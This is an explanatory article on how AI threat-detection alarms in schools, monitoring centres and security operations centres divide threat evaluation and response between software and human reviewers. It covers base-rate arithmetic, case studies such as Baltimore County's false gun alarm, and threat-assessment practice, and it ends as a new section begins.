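# Human intervention in AI alarm systems: who evaluates a threat and who chooses the response

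## How an AI alarm works and why most flags are false

An AI alarm system is software that monitors camera images, network traffic or conversations and raises a flag when it detects a possible threat, before any person has looked at the event. In a collaborative alarm system, a human reviewer then examines the flag and confirms or cancels it, and someone chooses a response, which can range from closing the flag to sending armed police. Schools use such systems to look for guns, and companies use them to find intruders in their computer networks.

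Real threats are rare, so even an accurate detector mostly flags harmless events. People disagree about how much humans should do to handle these alarms, but they all have to account for this problem. Some hold that a person must judge every threat, some would let software settle most alarms by itself, and others regard human review as a source of false assurance.

### One alarm from start to finish

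Baltimore County, Maryland, runs a gun-detection program called Omnilert on more than 7,000 school cameras. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the procedure. The software raises a flag when a camera image contains an object with certain characteristics of a firearm. Trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety review the image at once. If they validate the flag, the department notifies the county police, who begin a response. If they cancel it, nobody is supposed to take further action.

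"Validate" here means judging both whether the object is really a gun and whether the event is dangerous, to whom, and how soon. The second judgment is called threat evaluation. A pistol in a police officer's holster is a gun but usually not a threat. To evaluate the threat, a reviewer needs context from outside the image, such as the place, the hour and the person's role. Choosing the response is a separate decision, because a gun in an empty car park and a gun in a full corridor call for different actions.

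A flag can be cancelled at any time, but the cancellation works only if it reaches everyone who received the alert. On 20 October 2025, the county's reviewers cancelled a flag from Kenwood High School within about two minutes. The principal later reported the same alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first patrol officer arrived about 17 minutes after the cancellation. The flagged object was a bag of chips, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*.

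Other systems involve people at different stages. The school district in Louisville, Kentucky, planned to post three staff at each walk-through weapon scanner, Louisville Public Media (2023) reported. One would take part at the sensing stage by passing laptops and other known causes of false alarms around the scanner. Another would watch the video feed for alerts, and a teacher or administrator would carry out the searches.

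Some alarms are handled from start to finish without human intervention. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the security team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois. Since 2020, a router there has handled some network alerts in real time, for instance by blocking the address behind the alert. People still wrote the rules beforehand.

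### Why rare threats make most flags false

Each event a detector checks has one of four outcomes. A hit is a real threat that the software flags, and a miss is one that it doesn't. A false alarm is a harmless event that it flags. The fourth outcome, a harmless event with no flag, is by far the most common.

Three numbers describe the situation. The base rate p is the share of all events that are real threats. The hit rate H is the share of real threats that the software flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless events that it flags. A reviewer with a fresh flag on the screen wants to know something else, the precision, which is the share of flags that are real threats. Out of all events, a fraction pH are threats with a flag and a fraction (1 − p)F are harmless events with a flag, so:

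precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Suppose one scene in a million contains a real threat, and the software flags 99% of threats (H = 0.99) and one harmless scene in a thousand (F = 0.001). A million scenes then yield about 1,000 false flags and, almost certainly, one true flag, so precision is about 0.1%. The software's 99.9% accuracy across all scenes means very little, because a system that never flagged anything would be right on 999,999 scenes in a million.

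F is different from the share of flags that are false. In this example F is 0.1%, but 99.9% of the flags are false. Lowering F would improve precision far more than raising the hit rate. A perfect hit rate would leave precision at 0.1%, while cutting F to one in a million would raise it to about 50%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer security. His first example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He then considered a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds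 of its alarms to be real. With a hit rate of 70%, about 58% would be real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then care when the alarm went off. Later researchers have measured this reaction, which they call alarm fatigue. Axelsson acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions, but his conclusion does not depend much on them as long as intrusions are rare.

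A designer also cannot lower F without lowering H for a given detector, because a stricter rule flags fewer threats as well as fewer harmless events.

A detector that is useful where attacks are common can be nearly useless where they are rare. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, give a hypothetical case of 100,000 calls and messages, some of them from impersonators using synthetic voices or video. The defence in their example stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate interactions through undisturbed. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are against real attacks. That share falls to 8.3% if 0.1% of interactions are attacks, and to 0.9% if 0.01% are. In the 0.1% case, letting 99.9% of legitimate interactions through would raise the share to 47.4%.

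Field data from one site agree with the theory. Yang and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts that the Illinois centre's monitoring tool produced between 2018 and 2022. The nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of alerts were connected to a successful attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as evidence that Axelsson's limit still holds two decades later. The centre's network is unusually open, and Yang and colleagues do not expect its numbers to apply to every organisation.

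The other 99.99% of those alerts included attempted attacks that failed, which made up at least 27%. Another 49% were what security analysts call benign triggers, in which the software correctly matched an event to its rule, but the event had a legitimate explanation, such as an old program that the organisation keeps running on purpose. The analysts interviewed for *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, also attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. A benign trigger counts as a false alarm here because there is no threat. A more accurate sensor would not remove it, because recognising it as harmless requires a person or system that knows the context.

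An alarm that raises many flags can also miss real attacks. The network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks at the Illinois centre in the same period.

Some systems produce mostly true flags. In *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), Microsoft reports 80.1% precision for a detector built on generative AI, based on 1,088 alerts graded by customers in 208 organisations. The most likely explanation is a high base rate, because the detector examines security incidents in which earlier tools have already found something suspicious, rather than raw traffic. Customers who grade alerts may also differ from those who don't.

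The number of false flags at a given false-alarm rate F depends on how finely one counts events. If a system has 7,000 cameras, as in Baltimore County, and each minute of footage counts as one scene, it evaluates about 10 million scenes a day. A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would then produce about 10,000 false flags daily, more than any school safety office could review. A workable camera system must therefore have a far lower false-alarm rate per scene or count events much more coarsely.

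### What a second look adds

If a reviewer then checks the software's flags and confirms 95% of real threats but only 1% of false flags, about 10 of the 1,000 false flags remain. The real threat most likely remains too, so precision rises from 0.1% to about 8.6%.

Before review, the odds that a flag is real are about 1 to 1,000. This reviewer is 95 times as likely to confirm a real threat as a false flag, so confirmation multiplies those odds by 95.

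Suppose instead that whatever fools the software also fools the reviewer. A toy pistol that the software flags as a gun may also look like a gun to a person. If the reviewer confirms 30% of false flags, about 300 false alarms remain, the odds that an alarm is real improve only about threefold, and precision is about 0.3%. A reviewer with excellent judgment on ordinary scenes may still perform this badly, because the harmless scenes the software forwards are the ones that most resemble threats. A reviewer's score on a random sample of footage is therefore a poor guide to performance on flags.

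A second check helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first check's. An identical copy of the detector would confirm every flag and leave precision unchanged.

People and software seem to make partly different errors. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of fabricated legal evidence, compared how well people and four AI models told real images from synthetic ones. It measured the overlap in their errors as a correlation, which is 0 when two judges' successes and failures are unrelated and 1 when they fail on exactly the same images. The correlation was 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models, and 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found a smaller gap on questions about AI safety, with correlations of 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between two models. Both results suggest that a person makes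 a better second check than another AI model would.

However, none of these correlations is zero. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that in breast screening, the lesions that radiologists find hard are also hard for AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models made positively correlated errors on forecasting questions and, more weakly, in social-science studies. Prompting the models to reason differently from people turned the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. Different errors also help only if someone can tell which judge to believe. In the AI safety study, picking the right answer whenever either side had it would have scored more than ten points above people or the model alone, but the methods tested for routing questions between them gained little overall. None of these studies involved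 alarm reviewers, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a monitoring centre.

The careful reviewer in the example may be more accurate than real analysts are. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate security incidents, gives a human baseline from operational data, in which experienced analysts detect roughly 85–90% of real incidents and reject 70–80% of false ones. At those rates, precision after review in the one-in-a-million example would be between 0.3% and 0.4%, much closer to the fooled reviewer's result than to the careful one's. The comparison is rough because the baseline is approximate and a computer alert can be far more ambiguous than a picture of a man with a rifle.

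### When a flag justifies a response

Whether to ignore a flag depends on the consequences of responding to a false alarm and of missing a real threat, so low precision alone is not a reason to ignore it.

Let P be the probability that a threat is real, given everything known so far. Write C_false for the cost of responding to nothing and C_miss for the cost of failing to respond to a real threat. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_false, because the response is wasted or harmful only if there is no threat. Holding back has an expected cost of P × C_miss. Responding is the cheaper choice when P × C_miss is larger than (1 − P) × C_false, and rearranging gives the threshold:

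act when P > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false response does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, a response is justified when the probability of a real threat is above 1%. That probability is 0.1% for an unreviewed flag, 8.6% after careful review, and 0.3% after review by someone who shares the software's errors, so a response is justified only after careful review. The table below gives the total expected harm from each policy over a million scenes, excluding the reviewer's time.

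| Policy | False responses | Share of responses that meet a real threat | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 0 | none | 99 |
| Respond to every flag | about 1,000 | 0.1% | about 1,001 |
| Respond to flags that a careful reviewer confirms | about 10 | 8.6% | about 16 |
| Respond to flags that a fooled reviewer confirms | about 300 | 0.3% | about 306 |

With these numbers, an alarm is worse than no alarm if the reviewer confirms more than about 9% of false flags. Careful review is worthwhile as long as checking one flag is less than about a twelfth as burdensome as responding to a false one.

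The base rate, the two detector rates, the reviewer's rates and the costs are all illustrative, and different costs can reverse the answer. *SIR-Bench* weights detecting real incidents nine times as heavily as avoiding false alarms, on the grounds that a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but does no direct harm. If that weighting is treated loosely as a ratio of costs, the threshold would be 10%, and even the carefully reviewed flag would fall just short. When the response is to send armed police to a school, a false alarm can do direct harm, so C_false may be much larger than the cost of an analyst's lost time.

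Each possible response has its own threshold because a false alarm does more harm with some responses than with others. Ho and colleagues point out that calling back to check a large money transfer can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would. Sending a flag to a reviewer does little harm, so a flag too weak to justify sending police can still be worth reviewing. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes two mistakes: acting on every signal, which is costly when intruders are rare, and ignoring the signals, which makes the detector useless.

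### The weapon scanners in Baltimore City

Baltimore City, a separate school district from Baltimore County, uses Evolv's walk-through scanners in 27 high schools. School officials described the results at a hearing of the City Council's Public Safety Committee, which tldrgov's *Public Safety Committee* (2025) lists for 13 January 2026. According to CBS News, they said that the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning and that about 30% trigger alerts. Nearly all the alerts come from items such as laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one.

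These figures come from the school system, and reports of them differ slightly. WCBM's *Baltimore City Schools says AI weapons detection technology only used at school* attributes the 14,000 entries and the 30% to a pilot program, and reports that the scanners found no guns, rather than no weapons, in the previous year. If the figures are accurate, they imply about 4,200 alerts every morning. At that rate, over a 180-day school year, staff would have dealt with about 750,000 alerts without finding a weapon.

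In the city's 2023 trial of the same scanners, six schools recorded over 73,000 scans, more than 17,500 alerts and 10 weapons, according to Baltimore Fishbowl's *Baltimore City considers new weapons detection system for all public high schools*. A district spokesman said 1% of alerts led to a weapon, but 10 in 17,500 is about 0.06%. At that rate, searching a bag after each alert is justified only if missing a weapon is at least 1,700 times as bad as searching a student for nothing. Many parents would accept that ratio for a bag search, which is a mild response, but the same alerts could not justify calling the police each time.

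In a trial of Evolv scanners in the New York subway, police reported 2,749 scans, 118 false positives and 12 knives, according to City & State (2024). If every knife set off the scanner, about 9% of alerts were real, a much higher share than in the Baltimore trial. Part of the difference comes from a lower false-alarm rate, 4% against 24% in Baltimore, perhaps because subway riders carry fewer laptops. The rest comes from the base rate, since the New York police found a weapon in about one scan in 230 and the Baltimore schools in about one in 7,300.

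The hit rate in Baltimore is unknown because nobody searched the students who walked through without an alert. The district's chief of staff told the committee that the scanners seemed to be acting as a deterrent. That would explain why they found no weapons in a year, but so would missed weapons. The committee's chairman cited a settlement in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that Evolv's scanners had failed several times to detect weapons in schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles.

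## How triage is divided between software and people

At Baltimore City's weapon scanners, staff have to deal with every flag on the spot, because each one concerns a student standing there with a bag. Staff have more choice in how they handle camera and network alarms. Triage means sorting flags into those to close, those to examine and those to act on at once. Software can do part of that sorting, but which part differs between burglar-alarm centres, gun-detection companies and computer security teams.

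### Burglar alarms and video clips

Operators in burglar-alarm monitoring centres used to learn little more from a sensor than that a door had opened, glass had broken or something had moved. They phoned the customer to find the cause and, if that failed, sent for the police. *Seeing More, Doing More* (Webber, 2025) describes how video has changed this routine. Operators can now see the site and must decide, often within seconds, whether a person on the property is a threat. Webber works for The Monitoring Association, a US trade body for monitoring centres, and her article reports on a panel that included sellers of video software. Even there, the owner of an alarm company called the new task very difficult because people on camera behave so unpredictably.

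Cameras also send many clips of nothing important, such as a branch moving in the wind. Noonlight (2026), a company that reviews alarms for other security firms, says its software scans every clip and dismisses those in which it finds no person, without a human seeing them. The rest can go to an agent, who can also watch up to 90 seconds of footage from before the event and open a live view from the camera. The agent can close the event, speak to the person through the camera, or escalate it so that emergency services respond.

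Noonlight reports 99% recall (the hit rate) and 97% precision for detecting people. If these figures are right, the software wrongly closes about one in every hundred clips that show a person, and nobody reviews those clips. The 97% precision means that nearly all the clips it picks out show a person, but that person may be a delivery driver, so the share that show a threat could be far lower.

Noonlight also says that early data show the extra footage and the loudspeaker reduce false alarms by 45%. In 8% of cases the agent established that the person was an authorised employee, and in the other 37% the person left without being identified. Noonlight counts each of those departures as a false alarm avoided, although the person may have been a lost visitor or a would-be burglar. The 45% figure is therefore a reasonable measure of how many police visits the system avoids, but a poor measure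 of how well its agents tell threats from harmless visitors.

The customer's contract limits the operator's choice of response. According to IPVM's *Video Alarm Verification Guide*, operators who judge an alarm valid call the police or take whatever other steps the contract specifies. The customer has therefore chosen part of the response before anyone knows what the threat will be.

### The alarm levels of AVS-01

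Police who receive a call from a monitoring centre cannot see the video, so they need some idea of how serious the alarm is. The US industry has a common scale that grades burglar alarms from 0 to 4. The current edition is The Monitoring Association's *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard*, revised in December 2024. The examples in the table below come from a May 2024 draft of that revision, the association's *Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS) Standard*.

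| Level | Meaning | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No call to the emergency services | The customer cancels, or video shows that there is no threat |
| 1 | A call with little or no further information | A sensor has gone off and nobody has explained it |
| 2 | A person is present, or very probably is, with unknown intent | Video or sound of someone whom the centre cannot identify |
| 3 | A threat to property | Broken glass, or activity that is probably criminal |
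| 4 | A threat to life | A fight, threatening language, or a weapon that someone presents in a threatening way |

Under the draft's procedure, every alarm starts at Level 1. The centre then checks for the sight or sound of a person, and raises the alarm to Level 2 if it finds either. Next it considers whether there is an immediate threat to property or life. New information can also lower the level. For example, if the customer confirms by phone that nothing is wrong, the alarm drops to Level 0 and the centre makes no call.

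The step from Level 1 to Level 2 depends on whether somebody is there, which a camera, a radar sensor or a receiver that picks up the person's mobile phone can detect. Level 2 covers people "with unknown intent", while Levels 3 and 4 depend on what the person appears to be doing and is likely to do next. A burglar and a resident who has lost a key may both break a window, and the broken glass is the same evidence for Level 3 in either case. Software that only recognises people, like Noonlight's filter, can support Level 2 but no higher.

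However, the standard also allows software to make the higher judgments. *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01* (2024), a slide presentation by The Monitoring Association, describes alarm analysis as an "automated or manual process". The draft accepts software's findings as evidence at every level above the first. At Level 2, it allows for analytics whose footage no operator sees, and at Level 4, for software that recognises a predefined type of threat. A centre could therefore comply whether its operators judge intent in every case or software does so in many of them.

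The level also determines how much the centre checks before calling the emergency services. At Levels 1 and 2, it tries repeatedly to reach the customer or another contact who might explain the alarm. At Level 3, it can skip those attempts if the local authorities and the site's instructions allow it. At Level 4, it calls straight away. This order fits the threshold in the previous section, because a more harmful miss justifies acting on a lower probability. However, an alarm wrongly placed at Level 4 also gets the least checking. As a partial safeguard, the draft requires the centre to try to cancel its call if it later learns that there is no emergency.

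An operator can phone the emergency call centre or send the details electronically. On the phone, the operator opens with the company's name, the type of site and the alarm level. The police then use the level to decide how urgently to respond, so the monitoring centre evaluates the threat and the police choose the response. A customer's instructions alone cannot raise the level, which prevents a shop from getting a faster police response by declaring every alarm a threat to life. The monitoring centre must also record the information behind each decision to raise or lower a level.

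Compliance is voluntary. The association lists nine certified centres, including those of the large home-alarm companies ADT and SimpliSafe. The levels also apply only to burglar alarms, and they give more guidance on grading an event than on how an operator should study a video. In January 2026 the association began recruiting people to write a separate standard for handling video events, as Security Sales & Integration's *TMA Launches Development of New American National Standard (ANS)* (2026) reported.

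### Gun detection at ZeroEyes and in Baltimore County

Visual gun detection uses software more narrowly. The software alone decides which images to flag, but in the two systems described here it never closes a flag itself. Unflagged footage still reaches nobody, so a reviewer can correct the software's false alarms but not its misses.

ZeroEyes, a US company, sends every flag to its own operations centres, where military veterans and former police officers review it. The reviewer sees an image with a green box around the suspected gun. They enlarge the image, which the company says takes less than a second, and then either press a "dispatch" button or reject the flag as a false positive.

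Pressing the button sends the alert to staff at the site, the school's police officer and the local police. If the local emergency call centre uses a data service called RapidSOS, the alert goes there too. One ZeroEyes employee then phones the contacts at the site while another phones 911. The company's reviewer has therefore decided to call the police, and the school learns of it at about the same time as the police do.

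A screen with two choices is better suited to deciding whether an object is a gun than to evaluating a threat, because a guard's holstered pistol is neither a false detection nor a reason to send the police. In 2026, ZeroEyes described a wider task for its reviewers. They check whether the gun is real, whether the person is brandishing it, how the person is moving and who is nearby. They look at other camera angles if there are any, then judge how urgent the situation is. A reviewer can recognise a rifle in one enlarged still, but judging how someone is moving takes more than one frame. How much of this they evaluate therefore depends on what else the cameras show and how long they spend looking. The company says its fastest verifications take three to five seconds.

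After the call, the police take over the response, but ZeroEyes reviewers stay in contact with them and pass on the person's location and description until the authorities have secured the site.

Omnilert lets its customers choose the reviewers, who can be Omnilert's own staff, the customer's security centre, an internal team, an outside company or some combination of these. The reviewer receives a full still image, a close-up of the supposed gun, a short video and a map, according to Omnilert's *Real-Time Human Verification*. The reviewer confirms the flag with a tap or a click, which the customer can set to phone the police, lock doors, sound sirens and send a mass notification. In such a set-up, the person who confirms the threat also sets off a response that somebody else chose earlier.

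Omnilert argues that computers lack the intuition to judge human behaviour and intent, and promises that a person will always verify a detection. It also offers to deliver alerts "verified or unverified" to a customer's security centre, so that person may work for either Omnilert or the customer. When an alert arrives unverified, the customer's staff are the first people to check it.

Baltimore County has two rounds of review, first by Omnilert's team and then by the school district's safety staff. Omnilert told BBC News (*Armed police handcuff teen after AI mistakes crisp packet for gun*) that its team had verified the image from Kenwood High School and passed it to the district within seconds. The district's reviewers then cancelled the flag. Under the district's procedure, only the second review can lead to a call to the police.

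A second reviewer may stop a false alarm that the first missed, but may also stop a real one. Suppose that two reviewers each confirm 95% of real threats and 1% of false flags, that either can cancel an alarm, and that their errors are unrelated. About 90% of flagged threats and one in 10,000 false flags would then get past both. If their errors were related, the second review would remove fewer false alarms but also fewer real threats.

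In the county, a third group of people receives alerts but does not review them. The software alerts principals and safety assistants as well as the central safety office, The Banner reported, citing an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them from the police department. Baltimore County Public Schools says the notices to other administrators and staff are for awareness only. The technology doesn't prevent these recipients from acting on an alert, so the district relies on training and rules to make them wait. The principal at Kenwood acted without having noticed the cancellation.

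At ZeroEyes, therefore, a company employee who knows guns but may never have visited the school decides whether to call the police. In Baltimore County, the district's safety staff make that decision. They are more likely to know about a drama rehearsal or a guard's shift, but involving them adds a step. In practice, the county's decision also depends less on one person, because a dozen other people have the same image and could call the police themselves.

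Both arrangements are possible only because the software raises few flags. The Banner reported that Omnilert had sent the district's staff thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% had required the police. Even 10,000 alerts over two years would average about 14 a day, which a small office can examine one by one.

### Alerts in a security operations centre

Computer security teams rarely have that option. The nine-person team at the Illinois supercomputing centre received at least 24,000 alerts a day. If all nine spent an entire eight-hour shift reviewing alerts, each alert would get about 11 seconds on the quietest day and two seconds on the busiest.

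A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. It uses several detection tools, and a central system collects their alerts. Ndichu and colleagues, whose survey covers 87 core studies of alert screening, divide the work that follows into filtering, triage, correlation and help from generative AI. Generative AI can help at any stage but mostly supports investigation.

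A hypothetical break-in illustrates the stages. An intruder logs in with a stolen password from an unfamiliar country, creates an administrator account and copies a large amount of data at night. Three tools each raise an alert, and each alert has a possible innocent explanation: a travelling employee, a new member of the IT staff and a routine backup.

The software first filters the alerts. It suppresses some, usually because they resemble earlier alerts that turned out to be harmless, and passes on the rest. Filtering differs from making the detector less sensitive because it removes an alert that has already been raised, before an analyst sees it. If the filter suppresses the alert about the administrator account, the later stages have only two pieces of the break-in to work with.

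Triage software then scores and ranks the remaining alerts. Every alert stays in the queue, but when analysts cannot finish the queue in a shift, the alerts at the bottom go unread, which has the same effect as suppressing them. A centre can therefore leave most of its alerts unread even if its software closes none. The survey's measure of this is the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which an analyst makes no decision.

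Correlation software groups related alerts, so it supplies context as well as sorting flags. For example, it might combine the login, the new account and the copying into a single incident because all three involve the same user within two hours. The analyst then sees a sequence that is much harder to explain innocently than any of its parts.

Analysts divide the investigation by seniority. Tier 1 analysts make the first assessment, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents and escalate them, and Tier 3 analysts search for hidden intruders and examine the evidence intruders leave. A Tier 1 analyst can typically close an alert, ask for more data or escalate it. Language models can summarise the incident, answer the analyst's questions and draft a response plan.

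The organisation's own staff usually respond, rather than an outside service like the police. They disconnect a computer or lock an account, either directly or with software that carries out a prepared series of such steps. The person who evaluates the threat may therefore also carry out the response, sometimes with very little delay.

Some systems also train the filter on analysts' past decisions. If tired analysts routinely dismiss a certain type of alert, the filter may learn to remove it automatically, and later analysts will not see the alerts that could help them notice the mistake.

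It is hard to say how well the whole chain works, because only a small part of the research in the survey comes from working security centres. The correlation studies the survey compares in detail rely overwhelmingly on public test data, which may contain cleaner attacks and fewer odd but legitimate events than a real network does.

### Three modes of working in the A2C framework

The stages describe what has to happen to an alert, but not when software should hand it to a person. *A²C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule for the handover. Its name refers to three modes: automated, augmented and collaborative.

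A component called the rejector receives each flag first and compares it with rules and patterns already in the system. If the flag matches, the rejector sends it to a classifier, which identifies the threat and responds in automated mode, without human involvement.

If nothing matches, the rejector passes the flag to an analyst along with relevant background information. In this augmented mode, the analyst combines that information with other material, such as reports on current attack methods, and decides what to do.

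Sometimes the analyst cannot decide either, perhaps because the attack is new. The analyst can then start a collaborative exploration, in which the analyst and the AI review the logs and reports together and look for more evidence. Information flows both ways, whereas in the augmented mode it flows mostly from the software to the analyst. The exploration ends when the analyst is satisfied with the evidence and makes a final decision.

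Tariq and colleagues designed the framework around a known weakness of classifiers, which tend to assign unfamiliar kinds of events to familiar categories, often with high confidence. The rejector is supposed to catch these events before they are misclassified, so the framework depends on how well the rejector recognises them. If a new attack looks enough like a familiar harmless event, the rejector sends it to the classifier and no analyst reviews it.

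The researchers tested the three modes in simulations, dividing each test set into categories the classifier had learned and categories it had not. On KDDCup99, a collection of labelled network connections, full automation scored 33.4%, deferral to a simulated expert 35.2% and collaborative exploration 96.2%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects, the same modes scored 37.4%, 64.8% and 81.2%.

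Automation scored low largely because the design tested the classifier on categories it had never learned and so could not name correctly. The other scores depend heavily on how much the researchers assumed the simulated expert and collaborator would know. On the network data, deferral added less than two percentage points, since handing over a hard case helped little when the simulated expert didn't know the answer either. In a smaller trial, language models played both the expert and the collaborator and detected up to 85.7% of unfamiliar intrusions. No human analysts took part, so the results support the logic of the hand-over but don't show how much real analysts would gain from it.

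### Four divisions of labour

These systems differ most clearly in what happens when no person attends to a flag. At ZeroEyes, the police do not receive a call. In a centre that filters its alerts, the flags the software closed stay closed and the others wait in the queue. In other systems, the response goes ahead unless a person intervenes.

Many burglar alarms work in this last way for a short time. According to the draft of AVS-01, a control panel can wait for a set period after a sensor goes off, then alert the monitoring centre only if nobody has disarmed the system. This response is mild because it only brings in another reviewer, and the person who can cancel it is often the one who set off the alarm by mistake.

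Some systems belong in more than one row of the table. Baltimore County requires a person to validate each flag before the safety office calls the police, but it also sends awareness notices that a reviewer can cancel only after they go out. A2C responds automatically to familiar threats and leaves decisions on unfamiliar ones to people. AVS-01 has no row of its own because it grades the outcome of an evaluation and lets each centre decide how much of the evaluation to automate.

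| Division of labour | If no person attends to the flag | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every flag | No response follows | ZeroEyes; the decision to call the police under Baltimore County's Omnilert procedure; bag checks at Baltimore City's weapon scanners |
| Software closes some flags and passes on the rest | The closed flags stay closed and the rest wait for a reviewer | Noonlight's video review; security operations centres that filter alerts; the flags that A2C passes to an analyst, although its software may also respond to the others |
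| Software acts and a person can cancel | The action goes ahead or stands | Burglar-alarm panels with a cancellation period; Baltimore County's awareness notices |
| Software acts alone | The response takes place anyway, under rules that people set beforehand | The Illinois centre's router when it blocks an address; A2C's automated mode |

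## The case for a human judge

Baltimore County's school safety office does not call the police until a person has judged the flag. Supporters of this rule argue that a flag shows only that an object or a pattern of activity resembles something dangerous. Whether there is a threat depends on who is there, why they came, what they intend and what a response would do to them, and they think a person has to judge those things. After the false alarm at Kenwood High School, the county's school superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that the software looks for "certain elements", "and then humans have to verify them".

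If this view is right, better object recognition will not remove the need for a human judge. Software that never mistook a bag of chips for a gun would still give the same alert for an armed robber and for the plain-clothes officer who arrives to arrest him.

### Six kinds of context

The simplest kind of context is the place and its schedule. A camera system might flag a row of teenagers carrying rifles across a school field. If the school's cadets drill there with replicas every Thursday, the scene is harmless on a Thursday but may be an emergency on a Tuesday.

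A person's role can change the meaning of an event. A man who forces the lock of a flat may be a burglar or a locksmith the tenant has called, and the two would look alike on video.

Recent events also matter, because people's roles change. Suppose an access system flags a badge used to open a stockroom at nine in the evening. The employee may be counting stock, or may have lost their job that afternoon.

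A man who waits outside an office for an hour is unremarkable unless he has followed one of the employees before. Official records often omit this kind of history. The U.S. Secret Service's *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024), a guide for state and local police, gives the example of a man with a long history of stalking and harassing women whose police record shows a single charge of trespassing. A reviewer who looked him up would not learn about the months of behaviour that led to the charge.

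Nobody can observe intention directly. Software that monitors messages might flag the sentence "If he comes here again, I'll shoot him." The writer may be joking, or may have bought a rifle that morning. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Conditional Threat*, archived guidance on threats against people under Secret Service protection, requires evaluating the full context of such "if" statements, which can include the speaker's motive, the audience's reaction and whether the speaker was drunk.

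The likely effects of a response are also part of the context, because a step meant to reduce the danger can increase it. Suppose software flags two people for unwanted contact with someone, and the police consider interviewing both. *Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995) describes two such cases. One person has sent a celebrity a love letter proposing marriage and has done nothing else, and an interview may revive an interest that would otherwise have faded. The other is suicidal and has been stalking a former partner, and may respond to an interview with more extreme behaviour before the police can make an arrest.

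Many worrying reports need no police response. CNA (2025), a US research organisation, quotes a 2018 guide in which the Secret Service expected school staff to handle "the vast majority" of reported concerns with school or community resources.

Computer security researchers usually define context more narrowly. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) lists five types from earlier research: the characteristics of a device or user, their activity, their location, the timing, and the relations between events. The list omits intention and the effects of a response, perhaps because no sensor records either.

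### Making a threat and posing one

Investigators who try to prevent assassinations and mass shootings have long treated context as essential. Fein and Vossekuil, who both worked for the Secret Service, wrote a 1995 paper with Holden that distinguishes making a threat from posing one. Making a threat means expressing an intention to do harm, while posing one means being a real danger to someone, whatever one has said. Some people do both, but Fein and colleagues point out that many who make threats pose none, and that some who pose a threat never make one.

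John Salvi is an example of a danger without an explicit threat. At an anti-abortion protest near Boston in 1993, he called a man who had killed a doctor a hero, and the protest's leader told a police officer about him. Prosecutors later charged him with attacks on two clinics in December 1994 that killed two people and wounded five. The warning is easier to recognise in hindsight, because many people express such opinions and never attack anyone.

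Software that searches conversations for threatening language flags people who make threats but are only venting, and it misses people who plan an attack without announcing it. If 60 of every 100 dangerous people never make a threat, even perfect software of this kind could detect at most 40 of the 100.

Gun detection has a similar limit because an attacker can hide the gun. Omnilert's system did not detect the weapon before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. The company told CBS News that the gun was not visible to the camera. Reviewers see only the images the system flags, so they could not have corrected this miss.

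Fein and Vossekuil turned the approach into a guide for police, *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (1998), which the Secret Service still calls the seminal publication in the field. Investigators look for behaviour linked to an attack, such as choosing a target, practising with a weapon or following someone. They then ask whether the person seems to be moving towards violence or away from it.

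The 2024 guide lists 20 themes for investigators to explore, including recent losses, home life and an interest in past attackers. It warns against using them as a checklist, because none predicts violence by itself. Even in a preliminary inquiry, investigators may interview the person who made the report, the person of concern and somebody who knows that person well. A full assessment adds records, more interviews and sometimes a search.

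A reviewer who has one image and a few seconds cannot work like this. The Secret Service's method supports the claim that danger depends on context, but it is therefore weak evidence that someone at a screen will discover that context. The guide also makes an exception for imminent threats to life, in which the police respond first and then decide whether they still need an assessment.

### What security analysts know about their networks

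Network analysts usually have more time and more information than gun-detection reviewers do. To study how analysts use both, Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners online, then interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centres, five of which monitored networks for outside customers. Most interviews took place at the participants' workplaces and lasted about an hour. The researchers sorted the transcripts by theme.

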